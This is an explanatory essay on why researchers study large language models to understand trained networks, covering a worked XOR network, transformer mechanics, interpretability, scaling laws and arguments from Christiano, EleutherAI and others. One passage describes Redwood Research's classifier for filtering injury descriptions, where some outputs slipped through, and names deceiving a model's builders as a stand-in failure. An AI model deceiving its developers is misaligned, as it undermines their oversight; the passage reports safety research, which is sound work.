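# Why study large language models to understand trained neural networks

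## What is a trained neural network, and what is a large language model?

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes one number on. In a trained network, the weights were set by an optimisation procedure run on data, not written by a person. A large language model is a trained network with billions of weights that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Many researchers who want to know how trained networks work have chosen to study language models. That choice needs a reason, since there are many other kinds of neural network, some small enough to write out on a page.

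### A network small enough to read

After multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results, a unit adds a constant of its own, called the bias (researchers usually count biases among the weights), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network computes new activations for every input, using weights that stay fixed once training ends.

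In the online draft of their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) likewise describe a neural network as a network of small computing units that multiply their inputs by weights. In an earlier draft, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a tiny network, borrowed from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

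Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w1·x + w2·y + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The input (0,0) has to give 0, so b is zero or less. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) have to give 1, so w1 + b and w2 + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. Since b is not positive, subtracting it from that sum cannot make the sum smaller. So w1 + w2 + b is also positive, and the unit outputs 1 on (1,1) instead of 0.

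Two hidden units (units in a layer between input and output) are enough to get round the problem. Let h1 = ReLU(x + y) and h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1), and let the output be h1 − 2·h2. There are only four possible inputs, so it is easy to run them all:

| x | y | x + y | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

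The columns show that the unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, and the unit h2 stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are on. The network stores this whole algorithm in nine numbers: four weights into the hidden units, two weights out of them, and three biases, two of which are zero.

### How training sets the weights

In that example, somebody picked the nine numbers by hand. Training instead sets the weights by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats.

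Changing a single weight of the exclusive-or network shows how this happens. Suppose the weight from h2 to the output, call it v, starts at −1 instead of the correct −2. Three of the four inputs still give the right output, because h2 is zero for them. On (1,1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but it should be 0. The squared-error loss on this input is (2 + v)², which starts at 1, and its slope is 2(2 + v), which starts at 2. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from v gives −1.2, with a loss of 0.64. The next step gives −1.36 and a loss of about 0.41. After twenty steps v is about −1.99 and the loss is close to 0.0001. The procedure has found the rule "subtract two if both are on" using only the slope of the loss.

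In real training, the weights start at random values and all change together. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope for every weight by working backwards through the layers. People choose the architecture, the data and the loss, but not the weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers don't know in advance which values would be good, and they have little involvement once training is under way.

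### Why the same reading fails on billions of weights

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters (weights and biases together). Reading them at one per second would take nearly 13,000 years. Anyone who has a model's weights can use a computer to print all of them, along with every activation for a given prompt. But, as Quanta Magazine observes, these numbers do not provide an explanation or let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

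The small network was readable partly because each hidden unit responded to one thing that could be named in a few words. In large networks, a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research (research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its insides), calls this polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more properties than it has dimensions. Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the activations as sums of a few parts that are easier to interpret.

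It also mattered that there were only four possible inputs, because a table of all four would show whether a guess about what h2 was for was wrong. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10^50 different prompts that are ten pieces long, so no table will ever settle what a unit in a language model does. People disagree about how much this leaves unknown. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that engineers know the hardware and the arithmetic exactly, yet many of the models' capabilities came as a surprise.

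### What a language model computes, step by step

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. The computation starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The fragments need not be meaningful. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

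The network uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, in a large table whose entries are weights. It also adds information about the token's position, most simply by adding a second vector for "third token", "fourth token" and so on. Every position in the text now has its own vector, and the rest of the network consists mostly of parts that add to these vectors.

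Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". If the sentence goes on "was too tired", then "it" is the chicken; if it goes on "was too wide", "it" is the road. A useful vector for "it" should therefore draw on both earlier words. An attention head, the basic unit of this machinery, does that as follows:

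1. From the running vector at each position, three sets of weights produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. The head compares the query at "it" with the key at every position up to and including "it". The comparison is a dot product (multiply matching entries, add up the results), divided by the square root of the vectors' length to keep the scores moderate.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. In the example "chicken" and "road" get large shares.
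4. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and a last set of weights brings the sum back to the length of the running vector.

Later tokens get no share, since otherwise the network could copy the token it has to predict. Each layer has several heads (eight in the original transformer), each with its own weights, so different heads can pick up different relations between words.

After attention, the vector goes through a feed-forward layer, which is a larger version of the exclusive-or network. It multiplies the vector by weights, adds biases, applies ReLU or a similar function, and multiplies the result by a second set of weights. In the original transformer, the layer took in 512 numbers, processed them with 2,048 hidden units, and output 512 numbers. The layer processes each position separately.

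The attention and feed-forward layers each add their result to the running vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this as a "residual stream" that every part of the network reads from and writes to, and that description is now the usual one. Attention and feed-forward layers together make up a block, and a model stacks from 12 to 96 or more blocks. In the early blocks, the vector at a position mostly represents the token at that position. By the last blocks, it usually represents the predicted next token, because that is what the model has to output.

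At the end, one more set of weights turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. An agent, which is a language model that can call a search engine or other software, works the same way but can also generate commands.

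None of this changes the model's weights. A model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, but the examples change only its activations, and the effect is gone when the conversation ends.

### Pretraining and later training

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token at every position in a large body of text, much of it from the web. Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining used more than 15 trillion tokens. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If that token was "all" and the network gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82. Changing the weights to raise the probability to 0.50 lowers the loss to 0.69.

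Jurafsky and Martin use sentences with the last word missing to show how a task as dull as predicting the next word can produce something interesting. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes a fact about literature. Text contains a great many blanks like these, and whatever helps to fill them lowers the loss.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation answers a request. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", a plausible next line in a list of such requests. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training the pretrained weights further on smaller and more specific data. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss, but the data are tens or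 hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss.

Reinforcement learning uses a different training signal. In one version, a person or another model chooses between two responses, and training shifts the weights to make the preferred response more probable. The preferred response is not necessarily good; in one published pair, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, it contains a plain falsehood. In the other version, the model is given problems whose answers a program can check, often in mathematics, and correct responses are rewarded.

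Jurafsky and Martin remark that all of this, from training to answering questions, is just predicting tokens. That correctly describes the output, but it describes the purpose of the weights less well. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities no longer estimate what a writer on the web would have put next, because they also reflect which responses earned a reward. A finding about a base model may therefore not hold for the assistant that a company made from it.

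### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers who look inside networks use three terms, and the exclusive-or network has an example of each. A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents. For example, h2 represents the feature "both inputs are on". In larger networks, a feature is often a direction in the activations, a fixed pattern across many units that can be present more or less strongly. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes the idea that features are directions as one of three "speculative claims" about neural networks that Chris Olah's team at OpenAI made in *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper.

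A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. The small network is a single circuit, while a circuit in a language model might be a few attention heads and feed-forward units out of thousands.

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights to test what they cause. Holding h2 at zero changes the outputs for the four inputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network now adds. This confirms that h2 turns addition into exclusive-or. *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the same test on a language model with the unfinished sentence "The war lasted from 1732 to 17". Multiplying one component's output by zero lowers the probability of "35" from 0.40 to 0.15. Researchers also copy activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, and have used this to find where a model stores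 certain facts.

Copying needs some care because it can put a network into a state that no input produces. This happens even in the small network. If we copy h2 from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,1), the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which the intact network never gives.

All these methods apply to any trained network, including one that sorts photographs or one with nine weights, so the choice to study language models needs a reason.

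## In what sense are trained networks poorly understood?

The engineers who train a language model know its architecture, can write out its arithmetic and can run it on any prompt. So the claim that nobody knows how language models work, which is often used to justify studying them, is false if taken literally. But there are at least five things a person might want to know about a trained network, and the engineers know some of them much better than others.

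| What one might know | The exclusive-or network | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two inputs, two hidden units, one output | Known to its developers |
| Training rule | Gradient descent on the squared error | Known to its developers |
| Target function | Four rows of a table | Known as an objective, but otherwise only through examples |
| Learned algorithm | Readable from nine numbers | Known for a few parts |
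| Behaviour on new inputs | Follows from the algorithm | Mostly found by running the model |

Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that the architecture and the training rule are understood because somebody had to write the code for both. A company may keep its designs secret, but then only outsiders lack that knowledge.

How well the target function is known depends on the task. A table of four rows fully specifies exclusive-or. A language model's objective is also easy to state (make the actual next token as probable as possible), but the function that would do this perfectly gives the right next-token probabilities after every possible text. Nobody has written that function down, so developers have only a large sample of text to stand in for it.

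Anyone with a model's weights can find out what it does with a new prompt by running it. It is hard to predict what the model will do before running it, or what it will do across all the prompts that nobody has tried. Developers have often been surprised by what their models do with new prompts.

### Same target, different algorithm

Knowing the first three things does not settle the last two, even in a very small network. The exclusive-or network of the previous section counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. Another network with the same layout computes ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which is the size of the difference between the inputs. Here are both, on the four training inputs and on two others:

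| x | y | Counting network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both networks have a loss of exactly zero on the training data. Gradient descent would not change either one, because the slope of the loss is also zero. So a person who knew the architecture, the training rule and the target, and knew that training had succeeded, still could not say what the network outputs for (0.5, 0.5). They would have to run the network or work out from its weights which algorithm it carries out.

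In 1982, the vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and which steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. The two small networks do the same job on the four training inputs and could run on the same chip, but they differ at the algorithmic level.

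Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply Marr's levels to trained networks. They place the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at the implementation level, about which they think people formally know essentially everything. That knowledge does not by itself explain the algorithm. A person can work out the algorithm from nine weights in a minute or two, but nobody knows how to do this for a whole network with 405 billion.

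### Is the ignorance exaggerated?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He contrasted language models with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets a customer leave a tip because a person programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it made a mistake.

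Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject this kind of talk as "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They call it mysterianism, a term that normally refers to the view that humans cannot understand the human mind. They argue that people know the mechanism of a neural network because people designed and built it, and that people also know what the network is for and which function it is supposed to approximate. They add that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that companies use the word to sell AI by making AI seem mysterious. They also argue that surprises are not unique to neural networks, since all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, sometimes behave in ways that nobody can predict or control.

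The fact that people designed neural networks doesn't show that they fully understand the trained ones. People designed the architecture and the training process, but gradient descent set the weights, and the two small networks show how much the design leaves undetermined. Knowing the simple arithmetic each unit does is also not enough to know what the units compute together. A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, while three can, and a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs.

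Knowing what is in a network's training data is not enough to know which algorithm the network learned, even if a trained network is a compressed store of that data, as a sceptic might say. The same data can be compressed in more than one way. For example, there are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a network could either store all 10,000 answers or learn a procedure for adding. Gyges points out that a model trained on text full of sums has to do one or the other, and that nobody could memorise every possible addition. The two algorithms would give different results on sums that were not in the data.

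Guest and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that surprising outputs alone don't prove that a system is poorly understood. Nobody can forecast the swing of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) for long, yet physicists can write down its equations and explain why forecasts fail: tiny errors in measuring the starting position grow very quickly. The comparison with language models is limited because they involve no such measurement error. Researchers know the starting conditions exactly and can repeat a run as often as they like, but they lack an explanation, shorter than the run itself, of why it came out as it did. For a database they usually have one, because somebody wrote the rules by which a query selects rows.

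Their complaint about the word "understanding" is fair to many public statements, including some from AI companies, but less fair to the research field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a person as understanding a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. One can dispute this definition, but under it, researchers do not understand how most language models perform most tasks.

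The charge about motives also has some merit. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so he has an interest in people thinking that models need interpreting. But people without that interest make much the same diagnosis. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and are optimistic about theory, still call the present understanding of neural networks "primitive" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Anthropic's own researchers have not claimed that everything is a mystery. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying in 2023 that they know the mathematics of the trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. That the mathematics is known is most of what Guest and colleagues want people to admit.

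Amodei's "unprecedented" is harder to defend. Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Simon and colleagues mention steam engines, which came before thermodynamics and helped motivate it. Gyges mentions medicines that doctors use without knowing how they work at the molecular level. Amodei himself compares training a model to growing a plant, and farmers bred plants for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. In a footnote, he concedes that people understand many systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail.

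Trained networks are unusual because the part people don't understand is inside the artefact, in a program that no person wrote. People designed each part of a steam engine for a purpose, even when the general theory was missing. With a medicine, much of what people don't know is about the body. Plant breeding is the closest precedent, but researchers can read every number that determines how a network behaves, which breeders could not do for how a plant grew.

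### Complexity instead of opacity

Simon and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to a scientific theory of neural networks is complexity, and that opacity has little to do with it. The common phrase "black box" and Amodei's wish for an "MRI for AI" both suggest that nobody can see inside a network, but researchers can write down its architecture, data, task and learning rule. During training they can also record every weight, activation and slope of the loss. Few other sciences have this much access to what they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to being a physicist who knows all the particles and forces, and can measure and move each atom at will.

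The difficulty comes from how the ingredients interact. Each update to a weight depends on the current values of the others. The effects are non-linear, so a researcher cannot find the combined effect of two changes by adding their separate effects. The result also depends on settings such as the training step size, and on data that nobody has managed to describe simply, even though anyone who has it can read every example.

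This seems a better description than "black box", and it changes what would count as progress. Researchers already have perfect measurements of the weights and activations, so they need to find out which combinations of them matter rather than build better measuring instruments. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites activations that researchers already had, without adding new data about the network.

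Simon and colleagues are optimistic mainly about a theory of training and its average results. Such a theory might not explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, just as a good theory of the climate might not explain a single gust of wind.

### The scaling law: prediction without explanation

Researchers can already predict one thing about language models very well without being able to explain it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a model's loss on text outside its training data depends on its size in a very regular way, as long as data and training time are not the bottleneck:

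L(N) = (Nc/N)^α

Here N is the number of weights, L is the loss, and Nc and α are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. They found α to be about 0.076. To see what that means, compare a model with one that has twice as many weights:

L(2N)/L(N) = (Nc/2N)^α ÷ (Nc/N)^α = 2^(−α) = 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95

Doubling the number of weights reduces the loss by about 5 per cent, whatever the starting size. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. One doubling lowers the loss to 1.90 and raises that probability to 15 per cent.

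This is useful for deciding how large a model to train. But the formula contains nothing about grammar, facts or arithmetic, so it doesn't show what the larger model has learned that the smaller one had not. It also doesn't explain why α is 0.076 and not 0.2. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that prediction is necessary for deep scientific understanding but not enough, because a successful prediction can come from a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the data. At present, scaling laws are stable correlations that nobody has explained. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people also found by measurement and explained later.

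*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) helps explain where such exponents come from. It derives the exponent for a related law, which links the loss to the amount of training data instead of the number of weights. The derivation starts from two facts about text. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards a limit roughly as n^(−γ).

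Any correlation measured in P tokens of training data comes with random noise of about P^(−1/2). A network can learn only from correlations that stand out from this noise, so the greatest useful distance, n*, is where n*^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which gives n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss depends on the uncertainty left at n*, and the part of the loss above the limit falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

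Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. These values give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. The match is impressive because the prediction has no free parameters.

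One limitation is that the team could not measure γ by counting, because most long strings of words occur too rarely, so it estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests also involve useful distances of only a few tens of tokens, while today's leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. Finally, the derivation covers only the exponent for data, so α in the formula above still has no such derivation.

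Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a rival theory in which the details of the data hardly affect the exponents. On their account, the part of the loss that comes from incomplete training falls with an exponent of 1/3, because of how the softmax function behaves when one token is much more probable than the rest. The part that comes from limited width halves when the width doubles, because superposition makes features interfere with each other. The part that comes from limited depth behaves similarly, because the layers average out each other's errors. In a well-proportioned model, the width and depth parts together fall with an exponent of 1/3 in the number of weights. Data and architecture change only the coefficients, which set how large each part is to begin with. Liu and Gore find that published losses from several families of language models fit this pattern.

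The exponents 1/3 and 0.076 are not comparable, because Liu and Gore's formula has a floor and Kaplan's does not. The floor is a loss that no model can get below, since text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5 (numbers chosen for illustration). With an exponent of 1/3, doubling the number of weights multiplies the remaining 0.5 by 0.79, which lowers the total loss to 1.90. The formula without a floor gives the same 5 per cent improvement. After ten doublings, however, the formula with a floor gives 1.55 and the one without gives 1.18. Two formulas can therefore give the same prediction for the next model but very different predictions for one a thousand times larger, and without an explanation it is hard to know which to trust.

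It is also unclear whether the data and the architecture alone determine a scaling exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, varied the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, in a simplified network where training adjusts only the last layer. Plain gradient descent gave an exponent of about 0.12, and a more elaborate method gave 0.31. They leave open whether anything like this happens in large language models. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) concludes instead that the optimiser changes how fast a model learns per step, but not how much it can learn per example. That paper, published in September 2026, describes the origin of scaling laws as still under debate.

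Mathematically rigorous work is further behind. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), it covers linear regression, networks with fixed random features and, very recently, some shallow networks that learn their features, but no analysis yet includes attention. Simon and colleagues welcome Cagnetta's result but conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

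### What would count as understanding?

The definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests testing an explanation of a network by whether someone can use it to predict what the network will do, and whether they can use it to change the network as they intended. The two small networks show why passing these tests requires knowing the algorithm. A person who knows that the first network counts can predict that it outputs 1 on (0.5, 0.5), even if they have never seen that input before, and that it will add its inputs if the second hidden unit is held at zero. In the difference network, the same intervention leaves ReLU(x − y), which is 1 when only x is on and 0 for the other three training inputs. A person who knew only that both networks compute exclusive-or could not predict which network would give which result.

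Passing such tests a few times is not enough, since a wrong explanation can make correct predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what the network computes. Suppose someone says that the counting network works by comparing its two inputs. This explanation gives the right output on all four training inputs. But it implies that on (1,1) both hidden units should be at 0, as they are in the difference network. They are actually at 2 and 1, a mismatch that checking only the outputs would miss.

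They also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. A causal explanation has to identify the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, which interventions can check. A falsifiable one has to rule out some results. For example, the claim that a unit "has something to do with politeness" rules out almost nothing, but a test could quickly disprove the claim that holding the unit at zero will stop the model apologising and change nothing else.

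Finally, an explanation should be shorter than what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for this reason, but they point out that a zip file is also a compression and doesn't help anyone understand its contents. A printout of all the weights reproduces a model's behaviour perfectly and passes every test of behavioural faithfulness, but it doesn't explain that behaviour.

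Much of what a language model does may have no short explanation. Gyges suggests that a sufficiently optimised network might have no description simpler than the network itself. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing for CACM in 2023, doubts that people should expect to recognise what they find in a network. She argues that a network that identifies dogs need not have a unit for wet noses, because nothing makes it divide up the world as humans do. She concludes that deep learning is already a "white box" that people merely fail to fit into familiar concepts. That goes too far, since a unit that doesn't respond to wet noses still responds to something, and it would be good to know what. But her doubt does apply to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their explicit assumption that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They present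 this as a conjecture, and they think that if it is false, explaining networks through their mechanisms cannot succeed.

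## What is the case for studying language models in particular?

Most arguments for studying language models share three premises and a conclusion:

1. People understand trained networks poorly.
2. Language models are the most capable trained networks, and the most used.
3. Some of what researchers learn from language models carries over to something else that matters.
4. So language models are a good place to look.

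The conclusion is only that large language models are a good place to study trained neural networks, not necessarily the best one. Someone who thinks small networks give cleaner answers could accept all three premises and still study small networks.

The words "something else that matters" are vague because researchers disagree about what carries over, and to what. There are at least four versions of the argument:

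| Version | What has to carry over | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Route argument | Findings about today's language models, to advanced AI that developers build from them | Developers build advanced AI another way, or the findings stop holding as models grow |
| Specimen argument | Methods, findings or skills, to trained networks in general | The lessons hold only for language models, or other networks teach them better |
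| Argument from present use | Findings about a model, to what people do with that model and its near successors | Tests of behaviour are enough, or models change faster than anyone can study them |
| Scientific argument | Regularities in language models, to general laws of learning | There are no such laws, or other systems show them more clearly |

If language models never lead to advanced AI, only the route argument fails, because the other three don't depend on how developers build it.

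### How well the premises hold

Few people dispute the first premise if "poorly" means that nobody knows most of the algorithm a large network has learned. Abilities and failures that developers did not expect are evidence for the premise. Explanations of a model's internals would be evidence against it if they let people predict what the model does with new inputs.

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) argues that only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many domains. By reasoning across domains, he means combining information about, say, places, numbers and other people's goals in a single inference. A network may beat every human at Go and still be unable to do this.

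Rothschild argues that language leaves out most details and keeps the ones people care about, which makes it feasible to predict what comes next. All of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, as much as 36 seconds of very low-quality video. In a May 2026 note, he adds that newer reasoning models support his conclusion, and that "world models", some of which learn from video, would need discussion.

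Language models probably have the widest range of uses of any neural networks, which gives researchers more kinds of behaviour to explain. It is less clear that they are the most used, because networks that rank social media posts or filter spam run all day, including for people who never open a chatbot.

Rothschild's explanation also casts doubt on the premise that findings about language models carry over to other trained networks. If language models owe their abilities to language, some of what researchers find inside them may be facts about text rather than about trained networks. Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation of a scaling exponent from the statistics of text also suggests this. In favor of carry-over, Simon and colleagues report that different models often have similar biases and representations, which they count among their five lines of evidence that a general theory is emerging.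 But they expect the theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, so carry-over may be limited even if they are right.

### The route argument

In November 2016, before transformers existed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about what he called prosaic AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do any intellectual task people can. Christiano gave prosaic AGI a chance of more than 10 per cent. He thought research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people want, should concentrate on this case because researchers could start on it at once.

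An obvious objection is that nobody knows the details of the future system. Christiano replied with an upper bound on how much knowing them would help. Suppose each possible set of details requires a completely different approach, and the most likely set has a probability of 25 per cent. Researchers who prepare only for that set have a one in four chance of doing useful work. If they knew the details in advance, all their work would be useful, which is four times better. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely set. This is reassuring only if p isn't tiny, since with a hundred equally likely sets the factor would be 100.

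Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment research is worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is if powerful AI arrives later. If the chance of an early arrival is one in five (a number chosen for illustration), the early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected value of the hour and the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so over 70 per cent of the value comes from the less likely case. He also thought that prosaic AGI was much more likely if powerful AI arrived early, so a person could reasonably work on aligning prosaic AGI while expecting something else to happen.

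None of this was about language models. Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, and his main example was a software-run organisation that maximises its profit. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that same year, was similarly general. It described as plausible that future AGI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the time.

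In 2021, EleutherAI, a group of volunteers building an open model similar to GPT-3, narrowed the argument to language models. They took very seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer, built without any radically new insight. They wanted to release a large model because interpretability research requires access to the model itself, and because some abilities appear only in large models. Smaller models are much worse, for example, at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so they thought people could safely study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived. They said they would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do.

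In one example of such research, Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, began a project in 2021 to stop a fiction-writing language model from ever describing an injury, without making the writing noticeably worse. Its staff trained a second model to estimate how likely a passage was to involve an injury, and threw away passages that scored too high. Some injuries still got through, including in a passage where the narrator shoots at a man and the next sentence is "It had the effect that you'd expect."

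The injuries stood in for things that a powerful system must never do, such as deceiving the people who built it. In a Q&A about the project, Redwood Research doubted that the same process would work on superhuman systems, but expected it to provide a baseline for more elaborate techniques and to help solve practical problems that those techniques would also face. The project needed a fairly capable model because Redwood did not count a failure if the model had not understood that someone was hurt. That distinction would make no sense for a network that cannot follow a story.

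The argument that studying language models is a route to understanding advanced AI requires that advanced AI contain a transformer and that the findings still hold for larger models and new kinds of training. EleutherAI's point about scale casts doubt on the second requirement. If today's large models can do things that small ones can't, future models may do things that today's can't, for reasons that nobody could have found by studying today's models. Other critics reject the argument altogether because they expect advanced AI to come from a different kind of system.

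### The specimen argument

Someone can reject the route and still want to do the research. In *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* (2022), a member of a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who posts as jylin04 doubts that current algorithms will scale up to AGI. For example, a system that perfectly imitated all human text from 1800 could hardly have discovered quantum mechanics. Yet jylin04 chose to work on interpretability and the theory of deep learning.

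Any work on the safety of a future system has to assume something about that system. Stronger assumptions make the problem easier, but they are also more likely to be wrong about the real system. jylin04 therefore looks for what machine learning systems have in common with humans, the only known example of general intelligence, and settles on learning. Both acquire abilities by adjusting many parameters in response to data.

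If AGI resembles present networks, research on those networks applies to it directly. If AGI is more like a person, who keeps discovering new goals, jylin04 thinks researchers can still study today's networks as a warm-up, to develop tools and intuition. jylin04 admits that this may look like motivated reasoning, but can't think of another way to make progress on interpreting future systems.

There is some evidence for the warm-up idea. Chris Olah's team had studied image networks by recording which inputs activate a given neuron (another word for a unit). When the team moved on to transformers, it used the same method to find neurons that respond to short phrases or to vowels. So at least one method still worked after a large change of architecture. But the team used it on image networks before language models, so the example doesn't show that language models are the right place to start.

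jylin04 also holds that the burden of proof rises with the specificity of the research. A general technique for analysing neural networks may work on many architectures, while a study of how to phrase prompts for GPT-3 may hold only for similar language models. This means that the specimen argument supports some research on language models much better than other research. It is strongest for work that depends least on the network being a language model.

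Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, made a weaker claim in 2022, which requires only that researchers' skill carry over. It agreed with Redwood that hands-on experience of building alignment methods could be valuable even if AGI had an architecture unlike modern neural networks, though it did not expect AGI to have one. *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, which Redwood's Buck Shlegeris wrote the same year, also counts skill as a large part of the benefit. He suggests spending a lot of time with models and running small experiments, such as checking whether models of different sizes correctly complete "Grass is green, egg yolk is".

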